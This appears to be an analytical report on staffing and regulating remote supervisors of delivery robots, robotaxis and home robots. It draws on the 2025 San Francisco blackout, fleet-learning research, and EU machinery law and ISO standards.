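Delivery robots need field workers as well as remote pilots. Serve Robotics runs 2,000 sidewalk robots that call a remote pilot or a field worker when they are stuck or somebody attacks them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of pilots, so the ratio of robots to pilots can't be calculated from it. The field workers, called robot wranglers, clean and charge the robots, truck them to their starting points and rescue the ones that have tipped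 over. One wrangler had to check and load 27 robots before dawn, the newspaper reports in *Delivery robots have his old job* (2026). In the same article, the company's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that such jobs "scale with the robots". A rescue that takes half an hour with travel uses as much staff time as ten three-minute remote calls, and a company that publishes only its ratio of robots to remote pilots leaves that work out.

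### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

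According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests for confirmation began to rise far above normal and the agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at intersections, waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and started parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

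Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and, by the regulator's definition, left the car unable to continue without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove itself away. Staff or first responders had to move the cars in the other cases. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, and that nobody can tell whether the help was necessary without reviewing each stop.

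SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, counts 63 cars that people had to retrieve. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A fan-out calculation based only on calls from the robots leaves out these calls from people.

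Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a backlog caused by a "concentrated spike" in requests. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened in the six hours before the service stopped, and each had taken up a full minute of an agent's time, they would have kept only about 19 agents busy on average. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. It therefore probably had enough agents for the average load, and the requests must have come close together or taken much longer than usual.

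Fewer agents than the total may also have been able to answer a given request, because Waymo passes each one only to agents certified for that type, according to its letter to Senator Markey. Writing days after the event, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated about another cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He had noticed that companies in this industry manage requests poorly once they have more than they can handle, and he thinks this can make delays spiral beyond what a lack of staff alone would cause. He also saw in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents would have had to free certain cars first. A system that treats every car as a separate call can't work out that order. Warehouse robots queuing in an aisle could block each other in the same way.

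Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current size. It made the following changes:

- It can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests.
- A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can react sooner.
- It introduced a kind of triage for operational problems and trained its hotline dispatchers further.

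The first change should help most in another power cut, because it removes the shared cause of the requests. Waymo describes the alert as responding only to requests about traffic signals, so a flood that confuses the cars in another way might not trigger it. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city when they would increase capacity or how many remote operators the company has per car in operation.

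### Choosing which robot gets help

When more robots need help than there are supervisors, software has to decide which robots get it. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) call their version of this problem interactive fleet learning. Many robots share a few supervisors, and the robots' policy learns from every intervention, so helping the right robot now also reduces requests for help from all of them later.

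To compare ways of allocating people, they propose a measure called return on human effort:

return on human effort = average performance of the fleet / human effort

If one method empties 1,000 dishwashers with ten hours of human help and another empties 900 with five, the first yields 100 dishwashers per hour of help and the second 180, so the second scores higher despite emptying fewer. In simulation with 100 robots, the researchers' best method achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human help of the methods they compared it with. The choice of which robots to help therefore mattered a great deal, at least in those simulated tasks.

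In *IIFL (2023)*, a follow-up, each supervisor helps at most one robot at a time, either by steering it or by carrying out a "hard reset", such as standing a delivery robot back on its wheels. The earlier work treated all supervisors as alike, but the follow-up allows each to do a task in her own way. If one supervisor frees the stuck bowl by tilting it left and another by tilting it right, a policy that learns the average pulls straight up, and the bowl stays stuck.

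In both versions, software decides when a robot gets human help. Having people watch for problems and step in doesn't work when each person supervises dozens of robots. But software can send help only when it detects a failure, and current detectors miss many failures unless the company accepts a great many false alarms.

Return on human effort is also a poor guide to how many supervisors are needed for safety. Suppose a supervisor watches a robot for 200 hours and stops it once, preventing it from hitting a child. The measure counts this as 200 hours of effort and one interrupted task. Unless researchers include harm to people in the performance score and weight it very heavily, the method with no one watching the robot will score best.

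### How the job changes with scale

In a small fleet with one operator per robot, the operator knows the home. For example, she has been operating the robot there for an hour and has seen a toddler go into the bedroom. She mostly steers the robot and watches it in between.

A person who supervises dozens of robots works by answering requests for help. She joins in the middle of a problem, often without knowing what happened before, and leaves after seconds or minutes. She has to understand the scene quickly and recognise when the question is misleading. Companies can measure this work easily, and Waymo rates its agents on correctness and handling time. Tesla's operators can't connect to a car at will, and software assigns them requests from a queue. This protects passengers' privacy, but it also means that a supervisor in such a system can't go back to check on a scene that worried her.

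In a large fleet, some staff only handle incidents. Waymo's most senior agents form its Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, the police, passengers and tow trucks. Incident managers working around the clock and more than 100 on-call specialists support the team. They make decisions that wouldn't come up in any individual call, such as when to take the whole service off the road. That decision was hard on December 20. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the city's supervisors that the company hadn't paused service at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations.

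An incident manager for a fleet of home robots might have to decide whether to keep a faulty software version running for another hour or stop 1,000 robots wherever they are. She needs to know what the robots are doing across the fleet, such as how many are holding something hot or are on stairs, and none of the people answering calls can see that.

### Practice when interventions become rare

As robots improve, they request help less often. Waymo writes that its rate of requests per mile has fallen materially and that it expects this to continue. If a company cuts its staff in proportion to the fall in requests, each remaining person answers as many as before and so gets as much practice.

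The kind of call changes as the software improves, though. According to Motional's letter to Markey, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6% after its cars got better at avoiding them. The remaining calls are the ones the software handles worst, and they probably take longer, which lowers the fan-out again.

Emergencies may be too rare to give operators enough practice, however large the fleet. Suppose one in 10,000 calls from the 1,000 robots is an emergency, which is roughly one a day. Keeping 30 people on duty around the clock takes about 126 employees, so each handles an emergency about every three and a half months. Someone who handles 17 routine calls an hour in between may well treat the emergency as another routine call.

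Training can make up for some of this. Waymo's agents practise on recordings of real events and must requalify every six months. May Mobility builds simulations from interactions that an agent could have handled better. A company could also slip simulated emergencies into the normal queue to test whether supervisors recognise one when they aren't expecting it. This would require spare staff, since a supervisor can't answer a robot during an exercise.

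### The pressure to cut staff

Supervision costs less per robot as each person supervises more robots, but the savings shrink quickly. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour, going from one robot per person to two saves $15 per robot-hour, while going from 20 to 40 saves 75 cents. Having 30 people instead of 25 for the 1,000 robots costs only 15 cents more per robot-hour. Over a year of round-the-clock work, that comes to $1.3 million, and a manager who sees people idle for 17% of their shift will question the expense.

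Moving the work abroad reduces the pressure to assign each operator many robots. Astro Robotics pays its operators $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot, while Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* puts the average Japanese minimum wage at nearly $2,400 a month. An operator in Manila who supervises 50 robots costs about $6 per robot a month, so adding a second operator would cost little. But these operators are also training the AI meant to replace them, and a company with that goal may be reluctant to hire extra staff.

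If a company cuts staff in proportion to calls, robots wait longer for help. Suppose the 1,000 robots improve until each calls every 20 hours instead of every two, and the company cuts its team from 30 to three. The staff are still busy 83% of the time, but the average wait rises from nine seconds to over four minutes, because a small team is less likely to have someone free. To keep the wait at nine seconds, the company needs five people, who would be idle half the time.

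If all the robots then call at once, five people need ten hours to handle the calls and three need almost 17. The size of such a surge depends on the number of robots, not on how often they normally call. Better robots may cause fewer surges, as Waymo's cars should in the next power cut. But a much smaller team would have to handle the remaining events, which are the ones nobody prepared the policy for.

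Waymo says its staffing "will change accordingly" as request rates fall. At the hearing in March 2026, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked instead for a workforce that can grow quickly in an emergency. One suggestion was to pay companies like DoorDash to help stranded cars. Untrained people could push a cart out of the way, but they couldn't do much for a robot in someone's kitchen.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also limits demand on its remote staff. It monitors their workload and, when it is too high, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or offers fewer cars. A home-robot company could also delay new tasks such as laundry, which can usually wait. Delaying new tasks doesn't help robots that are already in the middle of one, so each robot should start only tasks it could safely abandon for an hour or two if nobody answers.

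## What standards and laws require of remote supervisors

A home-robot company decides how many supervisors to keep on duty, but European Union law now defines the supervisor's job. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027, to machines that companies sell or first put to use in the EU. It doesn't apply to Tau's service for customers in San Francisco, but a company that wants to bring its robots to Europe must comply with it.

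### The supervisory function

Annex III of the regulation lists the safety requirements for a machine's design. For machines that move around, it distinguishes a driver from a supervisor. A driver is responsible for the machine's movement and may guide it by remote control, which covers teleoperation. A supervisor oversees a machine in autonomous mode, when it must ensure all its essential safety functions without constant human involvement. The regulation calls the supervisor's job "remote non permanent surveillance". This is closest to remote monitoring, but the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time.

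The supervisor must receive information that gives her "a complete and accurate view" of how the machine operates, moves and positions itself safely in its area. The information must also alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require her to intervene. She may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The system must allow these actions only while she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and while its protective devices work. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

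Taken literally, the condition about seeing also applies to the stop, so if the camera picture fails while the robot is carrying laundry towards the toddler, the supervisor's stop button would have to stop working too. The drafters can hardly have intended this. A designer can avoid the problem by making the robot stop itself when the picture fails.

The regulation doesn't define "active", which could mean that the connection works or that somebody is at the other end. If a working connection is enough, a company could leave 1,000 robots connected to an empty control room overnight. The requirement also applies only "where relevant", so a company like Gatsby, which says it has no live operator, could argue that its robot needs no supervisory function.

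Remote assistance, such as telling the robot to skip the stuck bowl, doesn't fit the list of permitted actions because it isn't a stop, a start or a move to safety. A manufacturer could argue that such advice is not an order, or it could take the robot out of autonomous mode during the call and treat the supervisor as a driver. If two modes need different protective measures, the regulation requires a selector with one clearly identifiable position for each, or another method that restricts some functions to certain operators. A robot that walks under its own policy while an operator moves its arms would presumably need a separate mode for this.

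A machine that a person steers remotely must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, it receives a stop signal, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition legally requires a heartbeat signal for teleoperation, though the manufacturer chooses the time limit. The first would also cover an operator who takes off her headset while the connection still works. If the connection fails, the machine must not drop anything it is holding, so a robot holding a bowl has to keep its grip.

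The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to be safe without relying on a supervisor to prevent accidents. A machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk calls for it. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when a supervisor gives the orders. If a supervisor restarts a robot while a toddler is sitting behind it, the robot has to detect the child. This is sensible because a remote person reacts too slowly to prevent many kitchen accidents.

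Two other requirements would be awkward for existing services. A complete view is hard to provide when people are blurred and bedrooms are closed, although the regulation requires a view of the machine rather than the people around it. Designers must also reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, which includes avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and a work pace set by the machine. Tau's operator, who watches while the robot mops, has the first problem, and an operator who answers calls from a queue has the second. The regulation doesn't forbid either arrangement, but a maker would have to show that it had tried to make the work easier.

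### Home robots and the 2026 amendment

The regulation's rules on drivers and supervisors don't apply to a home robot that counts as a household appliance. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use where the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, but it doesn't define the term. A robot vacuum cleaner is plausibly an appliance, and a humanoid that empties the dishwasher and connects by Wi-Fi could be one too. However, the regulation expressly aims to protect consumers, and a machine that walks and handles knives presents risks that a dishwasher doesn't. A robot that a cleaning company brings to the house is harder to call an appliance for domestic use.

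The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026, changed how the EU treats machines that contain AI but did not change the January date. Before this law, both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, would have applied to a machine whose AI affects safety. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into Annex III, in rules that apply by August 2, 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that this should spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment, though the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

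The AI Act's rules are the most likely to add detail about supervisors, because they include human oversight, but they may arrive about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until then, a learned policy has to meet that regulation's Annex III as it stands. One rule there forbids machines with "self-evolving behaviour" from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. It is debatable whether that covers a policy that stops learning before the maker delivers the robot.

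Manufacturers also wanted more time to comply with the regulation's cybersecurity provisions, according to *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), which CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers, published in January. The official consolidated text of May 29 still contained the provisions, which require that no remote device communicating with a machine, including the supervisor's console, can create a hazardous situation.

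### A standard for robots that balance

A law like this sets goals, and voluntary standards describe ways to reach them. Once the EU lists a standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. So far, standards offer little guidance for remote supervisors. The European edition of ISO 10218-1, the industrial-robot standard revised by ISO (2025), has a table matching its clauses to the old directive. The table marks the directive's whole chapter on mobile machines "Not covered".

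None of three existing standards fully covers balancing robots at industrial sites, according to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal for a new standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap.

| Document | State | Balancing robot in a warehouse | Robot in a home |
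|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Published in 2025 | Not its mobility | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Yes, unless an operator alone steers it | No |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition valid, revision awaiting approval in June 2026 | No | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | Yes | Yes, unless the robot is a household appliance |

According to ISO, the draft covers balancing robots only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. A second part, on fitting the robots into a workplace, is to follow.

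The draft excludes robots whose driver or operator has sole control of their travel speed and direction, for instance by remote control. A supervised robot is therefore in scope if the policy controls its walking and the operator controls only its arms. It is out of scope if the operator steers it with a joystick the whole time and the software only keeps it upright, even though the fall is just as hard if it loses power.

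Many robots will sometimes act autonomously and sometimes be controlled remotely. Suppose a warehouse humanoid walks by itself for most of a shift but gets stuck in a doorway, and an operator spends two minutes walking it out. If "solely" describes the robot as a product, the standard covers it throughout, because it can also walk by itself. If "solely" describes how the robot is being controlled at a given moment, the robot leaves the scope when the operator takes over and returns when she lets go, and no standard would cover a lost connection during those two minutes. The first reading is more natural, because the exclusion lists kinds of robots rather than modes, and it is also safer.

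Even on that reading, the standard would need to specify what the robot does with a half-finished step during a handover, and who is in control if the link fails just as control passes from the policy to the operator. A maker could also avoid the standard by selling its humanoid as purely remote-controlled and adding autonomy in a later software update. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation's rules on drivers would still apply to the remote-controlled version.

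### Emergency stops, remote control and homes

ISO 10218-1 incorporates ISO 13850, the source of the emergency-stop rules described earlier, and IEC 62745, on cableless control systems. It also has a clause on a single point of control, meaning that only one place may command the robot at a time. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that when a machine has several control positions, using one blocks the others, except for stops. An owner with a phone therefore couldn't steer NEO's arm while a 1X expert was using it, but both could stop it.

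Like ISO 13850, the regulation treats an emergency stop only as a backup to other protection, and it lets the stop trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. For a humanoid, this could mean kneeling down. However, the section on stopping doesn't apply to a machine's travel, which has its own rules on slowing down, braking and immobilising that suit a forklift better than a robot in the middle of a step.

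ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for robots in homes. When ISO published it in 2014, there was little experience with service robots in real use, and BSI explains that it therefore did not adequately address the hazards of particular types of robot. The revision also covers commercial service robots. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on July 24, 2025, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute, and still listed it in the approval phase almost a year later. In its summary, ISO mentions functional safety and physical contact between people and robots, but not remote supervisors.

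Research won't fill the gap soon. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of them on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity or standards.

China is planning binding rules for humanoids. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On December 2 the ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for nine mandatory standards, including mechanical and electrical safety, Xinhua reports. One of the nine, on ethics, would define the responsibilities of manufacturers and operators and require robots to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are switched on, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Neither report mentions a duty to disclose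 that a person is steering, so a customer could know that she is talking to a robot without knowing that an employee is looking at her through its cameras.

### Rules for remote staff on the road

Rules for remote staff are most developed for road vehicles, but even there many are still proposals. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres from a distance. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that US robotaxi companies decide for themselves how much latency is too much, and argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. Markey announced legislation on where remote staff may work, their qualifications, the latency of their connections and what companies must report, and asked the road-safety regulator, NHTSA,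 to investigate. His office says his earlier AV Safety Data Act, introduced in the Senate in January 2026, would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stops and injuries. California has required a communication link between driverless test cars and a remote operator since 2018. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a state bill that would add duties concerning remote assistants, local incident technicians and manual override, with civil penalties for violations.

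### Who answers for a remote act

Suppose a remote operator, using a headset to free the stuck bowl, swings the robot's arm too far and hits the toddler. The robot's maker, the company that runs the service, the operator and the owner could each be responsible.

Under the Machinery Regulation, reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. A remote operator swinging an arm too far is easy to foresee, so the manufacturer would have to explain why the robot carried out the command so fast next to a child. A company that builds robots only for its own service also counts as a manufacturer, so these duties apply even if it never sells one.

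The operating company decides on training, shift lengths and the number of robots per person. The regulation mostly covers design and leaves EU countries free to make their own rules to protect people while machines are in use. Employers are generally liable for employees' mistakes at work, so the family would probably claim against the company rather than the operator. Liability is less simple when the operators work for another firm in another country, as Telexistence's do in Manila.

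Whether an owner counts as a driver under the regulation depends on what she does. Approving an Expert Mode session is very different from steering the arm. But an owner who steers NEO by phone from a train is responsible for its movement and is therefore a driver, though few parents who download the app will think of themselves as one.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a remote person fails to act. If a toddler reaches for a knife between two Expert Mode sessions, nobody at 1X has missed anything. The question is then whether the robot was safe enough to be left alone with the family. Tau's chief executive, by contrast, has said that technicians watch to keep people and robots apart, so missing a hazard looks like failing to do a job the company promised.

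Under the EU definition of autonomous machines, a robot sold as autonomous has to ensure its essential safety functions by itself, so its maker can't easily blame a supervisor for not paying attention. If the robot constantly needs the supervisor, that person is a driver, and the maker has to provide a driver's view and controls.

The Austin school-bus case comes close to testing these questions. A remote agent gave a wrong answer, the car acted on it, and the NTSB is investigating. But the NTSB determines causes, not liability, so its final report won't decide who would have had to pay if the car had hit a child. Waymo's recall a month earlier changed the cars' software, which can't correct an agent's judgement. The lawsuit against Figure is about an employee's dismissal and is unlikely to settle who is responsible for a remote act.

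For cars, German law requires the owner's compulsory insurance to cover the technical supervisor as well. A family with a 1X home robot would need to know whether any policy covers an accident that a 1X employee causes while operating it remotely, or one that they cause themselves while controlling it by phone.

### What no rule fixes for home robots

**Response time.** The Machinery Regulation requires an alert to the supervisor but sets no deadline for a response. Its limit for the validation signal applies only to the connection. A single deadline for all alerts would be a poor rule, because some problems can wait for hours and others can't wait at all. A regulator could make companies state how long their robots can safely wait in each kind of situation and prove that supervisors respond sooner, even when all the robots send alerts at once.

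**Staffing ratio.** The standards and laws set no ratio of robots to supervisors either. A supervisor can't have a complete view of six kitchens at once, but a company can argue that she needs one only when a robot calls, since her surveillance needn't be permanent. A fixed ratio would be easy to satisfy on paper, for example by counting people who are on a break or busy with the police. A limit on waiting times in the busiest hour would be harder to evade.

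The maker must tell users whether a machine requires particular training, so the maker decides whether it does. Instructions for non-professionals must suit the general education they can reasonably be expected to have. An employee who steers a robot in a stranger's home and an owner who steers one from her phone may therefore have had very different training, or none. Markey's planned rules on qualifications would apply only to car companies' staff.

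**Reporting of interventions.** Software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data on their safety decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year. A second log, kept for five years, covers safety-software versions and data about an "intervention". Elsewhere in the regulation, that word means tampering with software or hardware, so the log may not record an operator freeing 15 stuck bowls an hour. Authorities can see either record only by making a reasoned request to check whether the machine complies, and the public can't see them.

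A reporting rule for robots in homes could require the same figures as a useful video disclosure, including robot-hours and a separate count of safety stops. If the rule combined all interventions into one count, a company whose operators stop the robot early to protect children would look worse than one whose operators wait.
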